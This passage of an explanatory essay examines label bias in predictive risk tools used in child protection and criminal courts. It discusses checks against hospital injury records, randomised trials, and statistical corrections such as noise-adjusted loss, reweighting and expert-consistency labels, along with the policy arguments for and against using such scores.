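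1. Children with high scores have more hospital visits for injuries.
2. They have more visits because they are injured more often, and not because someone takes them to hospital more readily.
3. They are injured more often because of abuse or neglect, and not because they live in more dangerous surroundings.
4. Injuries are a fair guide to the other kinds of harm that the agency is meant to prevent.
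5. The same score means the same danger for children of different groups.

The data establish the first premise. The others are harder to establish. Children who have not been maltreated also get hurt, so injury visits are an imperfect record of maltreatment too.

Suppose that 10% of children are maltreated whatever their score, and that 20% of maltreated children have an injury visit. Among the other children, 5% with low scores and 10% with high scores have an injury visit, because high-scoring families live in more dangerous housing. Overall, 6.5% of low-scoring children and 11% of high-scoring children then have a visit. The odds ratio is about 1.8, close to the county's figure, even though the score in this example contains no information about maltreatment.

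Most childhood injuries are accidents. Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert (2012), in *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury*, examined 260,294 hospital admissions of English children under five with fractures or head or neck injuries. Hospitals had recorded signs of maltreatment in 3.2% of these admissions. If the share is similar among lower-scoring children in Pittsburgh, maltreatment causes about 3 of every 100 of their injuries. For maltreatment alone to raise the total from 100 to 173, the number it causes would have to rise from 3 to 76. If doctors recognise only a third of cases, it would have to rise from 9 to 82. The odds ratio of 1.46 for abusive injury is far too small for either increase, so accidents probably account for most of the extra injuries.

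Accidents also vary with where children live. In *Racial and ethnic differences in pediatric unintentional injuries requiring hospitalization*, Jeffries, Puls and Hall found that minority children had 6,263 more hospital stays for accidental injuries than they would have had if hospitalized at the same rate as white children. The researchers point to differences in children's surroundings and acknowledge that bias among doctors may contribute.

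A defender of the tool could answer that some accidents result from neglect, as when a toddler falls downstairs because nobody was watching. The first hospital comparison also supports the defender's case, since assaults rose with the score far more steeply than falls did. But the assault category includes cases where no parent was responsible, such as a teenager beaten up by classmates.

Results from another county tool give some idea of how much poverty alone can explain. *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that scores newborns for Hello Baby, a voluntary support programme. The researchers trained the model on removals before the age of three and checked it against deaths and near-deaths from violence, accidents or maltreatment among 52,520 children. Children in the top 5%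 of scores were 5.5 times as likely as the rest to die or nearly die in one of these ways. The ratio was between 2.8 and 3.3 when the researchers chose about as many families at random from those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, or chose mothers aged 19 or younger.

This is better evidence than the injury visits, because a child's death is recorded no matter who was watching the family. It suggests that the model captures something beyond poverty. But by these figures, more than three-quarters of the deaths and near-deaths were outside the top 5%. Mothers in the top 5% were about 31 times as likely as others to go to jail, so the model is much better at finding households in trouble with the law than at finding children in mortal danger. The researchers do not report the results by race.

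Most of the calls that the hotline tool scores allege neglect, which often leaves no injury. In *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants*, 70% of the maltreated infants had no documented injury before a doctor diagnosed the maltreatment. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* describes a model for identifying abused and neglected children from medical claims. The model's AUC was only 62%, and it wrongly flagged about nine in ten of the children who had not been maltreated.

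The Pittsburgh data have the same limitation. In the first comparison, 433 children had an assault visit within two years after a referral, but only 13 had a visit that the hospital attributed to abandonment or neglect. Those 13 had the highest average score of any category, 17.2, which is encouraging but based on very few children. A tool could do well when checked against injuries and still rank cases of hunger, filth or missed medical care badly.

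Vaithianathan and colleagues chose the Children's Hospital because most children in the county use it. However, its records miss injuries treated elsewhere, such as a sprained wrist seen at a local clinic, and the first comparison also dropped 19% of the hospital's records because they had no diagnosis or admission time. Caseworkers may also send children to be examined, so high-scoring children could have more hospital visits because the agency was paying attention to them.

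Cancer is a weak check on whether high-scoring families simply use hospitals more, because nearly every child with cancer ends up in hospital, whether or not the parents would go to an emergency department for a minor cut. Ordinary medical visits make a better comparison. Mathematica's *Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk* describes such a test in San Diego County, where scores from a California model were strongly associated with maltreatment-related injuries but not with other medical encounters. This suggests that high-scoring families in San Diego did not simply use hospitals more.

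Restricting the test to abusive injuries removes most accidents but makes the result depend on doctors' judgement. The hospital studies found that doctors suspect abuse more readily in injured Black children. Research reported in Contemporary Pediatrics (2025) found that hospital abuse codes used alone overestimated how common physical abuse was, with errors of 2.0% to 14.3%. Doctors may also be quicker to record an injury as abuse when they learn that the family has a child-welfare history. The tool uses the same history, so its scores could predict the diagnosis even if children with high and low scores had similar injuries.

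### The weaker link among Black children

The odds ratios for injury, abusive injury and suicide are all lower for Black children than for other children. One explanation is label bias. If investigators remove Black children more readily at the same level of danger, as they did in Michigan, some of the features that raise a Black child's score will reflect official attention and be weak predictors of harm. High scores would then be worse at separating Black children who are in danger from those who are not.

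The same numbers could arise from a score that works equally well for both groups. For example, a high score might add 4 percentage points to every child's risk of an injury visit. If the risk among other children rises from 5% to 9%, the odds ratio is 1.9. If Black children have more accidents to begin with, and their risk rises from 10% to 14%, the odds ratio is 1.5. A higher rate of accidents among low-scoring Black children could therefore explain most of the difference in the county's table.

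If doctors wrongly diagnose abuse in some low-scoring Black children, that could also shrink the contrast in abusive injuries between low- and high-scoring Black children. The agency's investigations or removals could shrink it too, if they prevented more injuries among high-scoring Black children than among other high-scoring children.

An auditor could narrow these possibilities by using Obermeyer and colleagues' test to compare the injury rates of Black and other children with the same score. If Black children with a score of 18 were injured less often than other children with an 18, the tool would seem to overstate their danger. The auditor could not run this test with the county's table, because its odds ratios compare high and low scores within each group and do not give either group's injury rate. Even with the rates, the auditor would have to assume that maltreatment causes the same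 share of injuries in both groups.

### Hospital records in a randomised trial

Random assignment deals with several of these problems. *Better Together?* (2025), by Grimon and Mills, reports a trial in Larimer County, Colorado, that randomized whether child-protection staff had an algorithm's support for a case, so families in the two groups should have been equally poor and equally likely to use hospitals. Child injury admissions were 29% lower with the tool. The researchers excluded hospital stays in the first 30 days after a referral, and checked the result by excluding the first 60 days, by which time most investigations had ended.

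The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, citing a 2022 version of the same study, reports that the gap in injury admissions between Black and white children also narrowed by 56%.

Such trials test whether children are safer when staff use a tool, not whether its scores measure harm. A tool with mediocre scores could still help if it led staff to read case histories more carefully. The choice of outcome still matters. In a 2026 trial in Northampton County, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, access to a score led to more foster-care placements among the highest-risk children and fewer later referrals. Fewer referrals could mean less maltreatment, or only that fewer people called the hotline about children once they were in foster care.

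### What courts could use

Courts have no source of data on crime comparable to a hospital that examines everyone. Phone data can show how fast a known driver was going, but no similar data show who commits burglaries. The closest substitute is for researchers to score defendants, interview them in confidence over the next year or two about any crimes they had committed, and compare the answers of Black and white defendants with the same score.

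Self-reports also miss some reoffending, and how much they miss depends on candour instead of policing. Suppose 40% of people with a certain score reoffend in both groups, but 80% of white reoffenders admit it and only 60% of Black reoffenders do. The interviews would show reoffending rates of 32% for white defendants and 24% for Black defendants, and a fair score would seem to overstate the risk of Black defendants.

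Studies disagree about whether candour differs this much. In *Measuring Delinquency* (1981), Hindelang, Hirschi and Weis found that Black teenage boys in Seattle were less likely than white boys to admit offences that were in their police records. Piquero, Schubert and Brame (2014) compared self-reported and official arrests over seven years among serious young offenders in Philadelphia and the Phoenix area. Agreement between the two was moderate and similar across race and sex.

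Both studies checked the answers against police records, so they can measure honesty only about events that the police recorded. A boy who denies a recorded offence may be lying, or the police may have arrested the wrong person. This method cannot show whether people admit the crimes they got away with, which are the ones an auditor most needs to know about.

Self-reports would still be useful because their errors have a different source from those in arrest data. If both measures showed lower reoffending rates for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score, unequal policing would be an unlikely explanation unless the police caught Black offenders less often. If the two measures gave different results, the auditor would at least know that the finding depended on the choice of outcome. Independent researchers would have to conduct the interviews, since few defendants would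 confess a new crime to the court that released them. The interviews would also miss people the researchers could not find, who may be among the most likely to have reoffended.

Surveys of crime victims do not rely on police records or on offenders' honesty. They help researchers estimate how many crimes lead to arrest, but they cannot be used to test a score directly. A victim may be able to describe a robber's approximate age and apparent race, but the survey does not identify the robber, so researchers cannot look up his score. The surveys also leave out murders and drug sales, since there is no victim to interview.

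Police reports that name a suspect, whether or not an arrest followed, would allow a more direct test. Researchers could link each suspect to a risk score, and the outcome would no longer depend on an officer's decision to arrest. The victim would still have to call the police and know who the offender was, so this would work better for domestic assaults than for burglaries.

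## Corrections, and the case for and against using the tools

Courts may never have a good independent measure of offending, and few child-protection agencies can link their files to hospital data. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to improve predictions using existing records.

### Choosing a different record

The simplest correction is to train the tool on a record that officials distort less. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, by Ignacio Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai, argues that drug arrests are so racially skewed that developers should avoid using them to predict recidivism. Leaving them out is easy but may not help much. In the Chicago study, models trained on one generation overpredicted arrests in the next even when the researchers excluded drug arrests.

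A stricter label counts only arrests for violence. This relies on police catching violent offenders at similar rates in every group, but the best estimates suggest they don't. About 9% of robberies by Black offenders lead to an arrest, compared with 17% of those by white offenders. Switching from all arrests to arrests for violence could therefore replace a label that overstates Black reoffending with one that understates it.

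Violent arrests are also rare, which makes it hard to train a model on them. Suppose police rearrest 5,000 of 10,000 released defendants, but only 500 for violence. The developer then has a tenth as many examples of the outcome to learn from. If the tool flags 2,000 defendants, including half of the 500 rearrested for violence, 1,750 of the people it flags will have no such arrest.

Convictions leave out many false arrests, but they depend on prosecutors, defence lawyers, judges and juries as well as police. Suppose police arrest 60% of offenders in North and 40% in South. If courts convict 40% of the people arrested in North and 60% of those arrested in South, 24% of offenders in each neighbourhood are convicted, and the two biases cancel out. If the conviction rates are reversed, 36% of offenders in North and 16% in South are convicted. An offender in North is then 2.25 times as likely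 to be convicted as one in South, compared with 1.5 times as likely to be arrested.

### Correcting for detection rates

A developer who knows how often the records are wrong can correct for the errors during training. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, adapted a standard method so that error rates can differ between groups. A model learns by reducing its *loss*, a penalty for predictions that miss the outcome. Write L(1) for the penalty a prediction would get if the person reoffended, and L(0) for the penalty if the person did not. In the person's group, m is the share of reoffenders whom police miss and f is the share of other people whom police wrongly arrest. The corrected penalties are

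rearrest: [(1 − f) × L(1) − m × L(0)] / (1 − m − f),

no rearrest: [(1 − m) × L(0) − f × L(1)] / (1 − m − f).

On average, these penalties equal the ones that the true outcomes would have produced, as long as m and f add up to less than 1.

If there are no false arrests and police catch half of a group's reoffenders, the formula sets the penalty for each rearrest at 2 × L(1) − L(0). Each rearrest therefore counts as two reoffenders and minus one non-reoffender. The second reoffender represents someone police missed, whom the data wrongly count as a non-reoffender, and the subtraction cancels that error.

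Wang and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS data. They treated the recorded rearrests as true, changed some of them at different rates for Black and white men and women, and checked the resulting models against the original records. They also required every model to keep error rates similar across the four groups.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy | Largest gap in error rates (percentage points) |
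|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.0% | 5.9 |
| Altered, no correction | 53.7% | 12.9 |
| Altered, corrected using the true error rates | 65.7% | 0.9 |
| Altered, corrected using estimated error rates | 58.8% | 2.5 |

The correction recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy when the researchers used the true error rates, but less than half when they estimated them. In a similar test on violent rearrests, correcting with estimated rates left a slightly larger gap between groups than making no correction.

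They estimated the rates using *confident learning*. They trained a model on the faulty labels, then counted a person with no rearrest as a probable error if that person's predicted chance of rearrest was at least as high as the average prediction for rearrested people in the same group. In real data, a man with a high score and no rearrest could be a reoffender whom police missed or a high-risk man who did not reoffend. The 2025 method by Li and colleagues for finding mislabelled data applies confident learning to each group separately and has the same difficulty distinguishing these cases.

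The error rates therefore have to come from outside the arrest data, for example from national surveys. Even accurate rates can mislead, because this method applies the same ones to everyone in a group. In the rough calculation for Tennessee, Memphis's low arrest rate for simple assault brought the statewide arrest rate down to 40% for Black offenders and 53% for white offenders. If a developer used those figures in Nashville, where the rate was 54% for everyone, the correction would create a racial bias that was not in the city's records, because the tool would overestimate Black defendants' risk by about a third and white defendants' risk hardly at all.

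Trying to make a model fair without accounting for label errors can also do harm. In census data on income, Wang and colleagues changed 30% of women's labels at random, then required the model to have similar false negative rates for both sexes. Its accuracy for men fell from 80% to 73%, even though none of the men's labels had been changed.

The paper's formulas for recovering true error rates from recorded ones are less reliable than the corrected loss. In the earlier worked audit, the tool flagged 75% of reoffenders in the heavily policed group, but the formula gives 66%. The proof assumes that among people with the same record, the tool flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders equally often, which contradicts the paper's account of how the errors arise.

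### Reweighting the cases

Developers can avoid estimating error rates if they are willing to assume something about the truth. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Heinrich Jiang and Ofir Nachum assume that the true labels already meet a chosen standard of fairness. If the standard is demographic parity, this means that every group really reoffends at the same rate. They also assume that the people who produced the records stayed as close to the truth as their bias allowed. From these two assumptions they derive

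true probability of y ∝ recorded probability of y × exp(λ × c),

where y is the outcome (0 or 1), c is a number that depends on the outcome and the person's group, and λ reflects the strength of the bias. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to".

The developer keeps every label as recorded and changes how much each case counts in training. The developer trains a model, measures the gap between groups, adjusts the weights, and repeats these steps until the gap closes. Jiang and Nachum see a legal advantage in keeping the labels, because a court could regard changing them as training on falsified data.

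In the earlier example, 24% of people in North and 16% in South are rearrested. Counting each rearrested person in North as 0.79 of a person and each one in South as 1.31 brings both rates to 20%. This is half the true rate, but the comparison is now correct because 40% of people in each neighbourhood reoffend. However, the same records could arise if 48% of people in North and 32% in South reoffended and police caught half of them in each neighbourhood. Reweighting would then erase a real difference, and nobody could detect the mistake from the arrest data.

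The choice of fairness standard also matters. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) analyses a case where one group's labels are accurate and the other group's records miss some positive outcomes, such as reoffending. Under certain conditions, requiring *equal opportunity*, meaning equal false negative rates, produces the best possible model. Requiring equalised odds does not, because a perfect tool would flag the reoffenders whom police missed, and those flags would look like false alarms in the records. This would raise the tool's apparent false positive rate in that group, so it would fail the test. Demographic parity is also inadequate in this setting.

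### Learning from cases on which staff agree

Past decisions by child-welfare hotline staff are another source of information about which children are in danger. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, proposed using those decisions as labels in cases where nearly all staff would agree.

Only one screener decides each call, so the researchers have to infer whether other screeners would agree. They train a model to predict screeners' decisions and select the calls where it is at least 95% sure. They then estimate how much each screener's past cases influence the prediction, and drop calls where the prediction depends on only a few screeners. The remaining calls are relabeled with the staff decision, and all others keep the recorded outcome. The researchers prove that the new labels are at least as accurate overall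 as the recorded outcomes if staff decisions are right at least as often as the records on the relabeled calls.

They tested the method on 46,544 calls made to Allegheny County's hotline before the county had its tool. A model trained on removals gave too little priority to cases in which investigators later substantiated the allegation or offered the family services. The combined model gave these cases higher priority and still predicted removals well. It had little effect on the racial mix, with calls involving a Black child making up 50% of the highest-scoring quarter, compared with 49% under the removal model.

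Investigators also decide whether to substantiate an allegation or offer services, so the test shows that the combined model better reflects what the agency considers serious, not that it is better at finding children in danger. The combined model's advantage is that it can identify families who need help but not a removal. These families are negative examples when the label is removal alone.

Agreement among staff can also come from a prejudice they share. The researchers tested this with emergency-room records and 20 simulated experts who decided which patients needed priority. When every expert denied priority to 80% of the women who needed it, the method still did slightly better than a model trained only on recorded outcomes, with an AUC of 0.807 against 0.795. When every expert denied priority to all women, the method's AUC fell to 0.602.

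The method therefore excludes many biases that only make a decision somewhat more likely. But a modest bias can still affect the labels near the 95% cutoff. If staff screen in a certain kind of call 92% of the time for white families and 97% for Black families, only the Black families' labels will change.

### When the decision changes the error

The corrections so far assume that a decision about a person does not affect how accurate that person's record is. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* by reanalysing the health-care data. Among patients without high medical needs, medical costs wrongly indicated high needs for 64% of those in the special-care programme and 37% of those outside it. Doctors watch patients in the programme more closely, which raises the patients' costs. Similarly, an investigation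 could make later reports about a family more likely even if the child were safe.

The researchers combined the corrected loss with the methods for estimating what would happen without an intervention. They used separate error rates for people who received the intervention and people who did not, and gave extra weight to people who were unlikely to get the decision they got. This method requires the three earlier assumptions of consistency, exchangeability and positivity. It also requires a fourth assumption, that everyone with the same true outcome and the same decision is equally likely to have a wrong record.

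Developers can calculate the error rates if they know the true risk for two suitable kinds of case, or for one kind of case and the population as a whole. Suppose that, without an investigation, 8% of families in which a child is certainly safe would be reported again. The false-record rate is then 8%. If 10% of all children would come to harm and 12% would be reported again, the detection rate d satisfies

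0.12 = 0.10 × d + 0.90 × 0.08,

so d is 48%. A child with a 20% chance of a new report would then have a 30% risk of harm. The difficulty is finding the starting figures. Few agencies can identify a kind of family that is certainly safe, and nobody has a reliable count of all the children who come to harm.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which they knew the true outcomes. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted what would happen without an intervention.

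| Model | Records miss 40% of events, none false | Records miss 20% of events, 20% false-record rate |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 54% | 55% |
| Corrects only for the intervention | 51% | 75% |
| Corrects for both, estimated error rates | 69% | 67% |
| Corrects for both, known error rates | 74% | 73% |
| Trained on true outcomes | 77% | 77% |

Correcting for only one problem can leave a model no better than an uncorrected one, as the first column shows. In the second column, correcting the label made predictions slightly worse even with the right error rates, because the two kinds of error were equally common and largely cancelled out at the cutoff. Across the five settings tested, the full method was 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate when it had to estimate the error rates. The researchers had designed the data to satisfy the assumptions behind those estimates, so the rates would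 probably be harder to estimate from real records.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Some researchers say that making a court tool fairer also makes it less accurate, so courts will release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object that these researchers measure accuracy by rearrests. If arrests overstate Black defendants' risk, lowering their scores could make the tool worse at predicting rearrest and better at predicting crime. The adjustment would not reduce public safety as long as it was no larger than the bias in the arrest data.

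The paper has no data on offending, so it cannot show how large an adjustment should be. It also tests models that meet demographic parity or equalised odds, the two standards that *Recovering from Biased Data* found inadequate for this kind of error.

The paper reports that demographic parity reduced accuracy by 31% for Black defendants, but this figure seems to measure agreement with COMPAS's own scores. A separate comparison with two-year rearrest records is more useful, and the percentages below come from its counts for 621 Black defendants and 623 others. The paper uses a separate ordinary model for each fairness standard.

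| Model | Black defendants rated low risk | Others rated low risk | Correct about rearrest, Black defendants | Correct about rearrest, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, first test | 65% | 87% | 73% | 76% |
| Demographic parity | 98% | 99% | 59% | 72% |
| Ordinary model, second test | 52% | 78% | 75% | 78% |
| Equalised odds | 75% | 90% | 74% | 78% |

The demographic parity model treated the groups alike by rating almost everyone low risk. It rated 204 fewer Black defendants high risk than the ordinary model did, and police had rearrested 143 of those 204. The change would reduce accuracy about reoffending unless at least 102 of the 204 did not reoffend. Only 61 had no rearrest, so at least 41 of the 143 rearrests would have to be mistaken, or for conduct the court was not trying to prevent.

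Heavier policing alone cannot close that gap. If police catch a man because they patrol his street more often, he has still reoffended. If any of the 61 reoffended without being caught, the loss of accuracy would be larger. The people police missed in lightly policed groups should have higher scores, but this model also rates nearly all of them low risk.

The argument is stronger if the court wants to prevent only violent crime, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai take to be the aim. Many rearrests are for something else, so a tool could become worse at predicting rearrest without becoming worse at predicting violence. But if arrests understate violence by Black offenders, lowering Black defendants' scores might make those scores less accurate.

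The equalised odds model is better evidence that a tool can be made fairer with little loss of accuracy. It rated many more Black defendants low risk and was almost as accurate at predicting rearrest, so the result does not depend on any claim about biased arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also cite researchers who argue that a prediction problem usually has several equally accurate models, some with smaller disparities. The ACLU's audit in Allegheny County fits this view, since dropping the juvenile probation data barely changed the tool's AUC.

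### The comparison with human judgement

Judges and hotline workers use the same arrest records and case files as the software, so refusing to use a tool doesn't remove label bias from their decisions. Defenders therefore argue that a tool should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide alone. Those people have their own biases. According to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges in Virginia gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24% longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score.

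The best objection is that most comparisons between people and tools are biased towards the tools. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research showing that algorithms predict better than people usually assumes that the recorded outcome is what the decision-maker cares about. Suppose people in two neighbourhoods, North and South, reoffend equally often, but police patrol North more heavily. A judge who knows about the patrols and releases people from both at the same rate would look worse, judged by rearrests, than a tool that gives everyone from North a higher score.

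A statewide tool repeats the same error in every courtroom, whereas one judge's mistaken belief about a neighbourhood affects the cases in one courtroom, and other judges may not share it. But a state can find and correct an error in one formula more easily than the mistaken beliefs of hundreds of judges, provided it has data that reveal the error.

### How officials use the scores

A score affects people only through what officials do with it. Virginia's judges changed their sentencing when the state introduced its risk tool, then came to rely on it less. They sentenced defendants under 23 to terms nearly 30% shorter than those of older defendants at the same risk level. If they had followed the tool strictly, they would have sent far fewer people to prison, but recidivism would have risen slightly and young defendants would have received relatively longer sentences. Researchers detected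 no fall in crime from the way judges actually used the tool. They suggest that this was partly because judges were pursuing aims other than preventing crime, and a more accurate label would not change those aims.

A Kentucky law made risk assessment mandatory in pretrial release decisions. Before the law, rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely to be detained than defendants elsewhere, but the gap later reversed. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai blame the choice of outcome variable for such unpredictable effects. But rural areas responded more to the law, which could have happened with any label.

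*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how hotline workers in Allegheny County responded when a technical fault caused their tool to display some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

This is reassuring about software faults but less so about label bias. A worker who has heard the call and looked up the family's history may notice that a score doesn't fit the case. But if the tool is biased because investigators remove children too readily from parents with a disability, the score may seem reasonable to a worker who shares the investigators' view of those parents.

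De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people reduced an algorithm's disparities by using information the software did not have. But they also cite evidence that a tool can change what people pay attention to. If hotline staff learn to look for cases likely to end in removal, they may screen out families whom earlier support could have helped.

The strongest evidence that a tool can help despite its faults is Grimon and Mills's randomised trial in Colorado, in which fewer children went to hospital with injuries when staff had the tool. But the trial tested one tool in one county, and a court could not expect the same benefit from a tool that predicts arrests.

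### Predictions from an unequal past

The legal scholar Sandra Mayson's broader objection, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), is that any method of prediction will carry past inequality forward in a racially unequal society, because every prediction uses the past to guess the future. This applies to a judge's intuition as much as to an algorithm, so she doesn't think rejecting algorithms would solve the problem. She wants the law to specify which risks matter and to accept that some may be impossible to measure without racial distortion. She argues that those risks cannot justify coercion. Where officials can measure a risk reliably, she wants them to respond with support instead of restraint whenever possible.

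Her argument covers both false differences in the records and real differences in offending that past injustice helped to cause. Better labels could in principle remove the false differences but not the real ones, so a court that detained people based on accurate scores would still detain more people from the disadvantaged group.

The best reply is that ignoring real risk also harms disadvantaged people. Most violence occurs between people of the same race, so if a court releases someone dangerous, the next victim will often be of the same race as that person. This argument is strong for violent crime but weak for drug possession or missed court dates. It also requires a tool that can identify dangerous people, and rearrest data are weak evidence that a tool can do so.

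### Acting on forecasts of official action

A tool trained on arrests or removals partly predicts what officials will do. Critics argue that such a prediction should not justify more official action, because the agency would be treating its own past behaviour as evidence against a family or defendant. Chicago police kept a list meant to predict who would be involved in gun violence, as a victim or a perpetrator. According to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, officers allegedly used it as an informal list of suspects, and it predicted arrests rather than involvement in shootings.

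One defence of the tools is that officials usually act for a reason. Police arrest many people who have committed crimes, and judges order removals after hearing evidence, so a forecast of their actions contains some information about danger. The county tools' imperfect links with hospital injuries and child deaths support this.

The objection is strongest when the score directly triggers the kind of action it predicts, and weaker when someone gathers new evidence first. In Allegheny County, a high score leads to an investigation by someone who never sees the score. The investigator can find that the child is safe, but the family still goes through the investigation. In Louisiana, a score of moderate or high risk rules out a parole hearing, so the prisoner has no chance to show the board that the score is wrong.

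Cofone and Khern-am-nuai propose that when a tool has a proven discriminatory effect, its provider should have to show that the outcome variable is adequate. This would at least put the burden of proof on the party with access to the data. A provider could meet that burden for a tool that predicts missed court dates to decide who gets court reminders, because the reminders are meant to prevent missed court dates. Meeting it would be much harder for a tool that recommends detention based on predicted arrests.

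### Help instead of punishment

Many people who distrust risk scores would accept them for offering help. A false alarm then means a family gets an unnecessary visit or a defendant gets an unnecessary text message. Allegheny County's voluntary Hello Baby programme uses risk scores this way.

Label bias can still do harm in a programme that offers support, because people whose needs go unrecorded miss out. The health-care tool offered extra support, and its biased label kept sicker Black patients out. A voluntary family programme that relied on agency records could similarly overlook isolated families whom officials rarely see.

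A high risk score also does not show that a programme will help the family. Two mothers may be equally likely to neglect a child, one because she cannot afford childcare and the other because of an addiction that the programme cannot treat. To decide whom to help, an agency needs to know how much the programme would change each family's risk, which ordinary risk scores do not estimate.

Developers also cannot guarantee that a score will continue to be used to offer help. Parents who accept a home visit let in someone who may have to report what they see. Louisiana's parole formula was originally meant to identify prisoners who needed counselling or classes.
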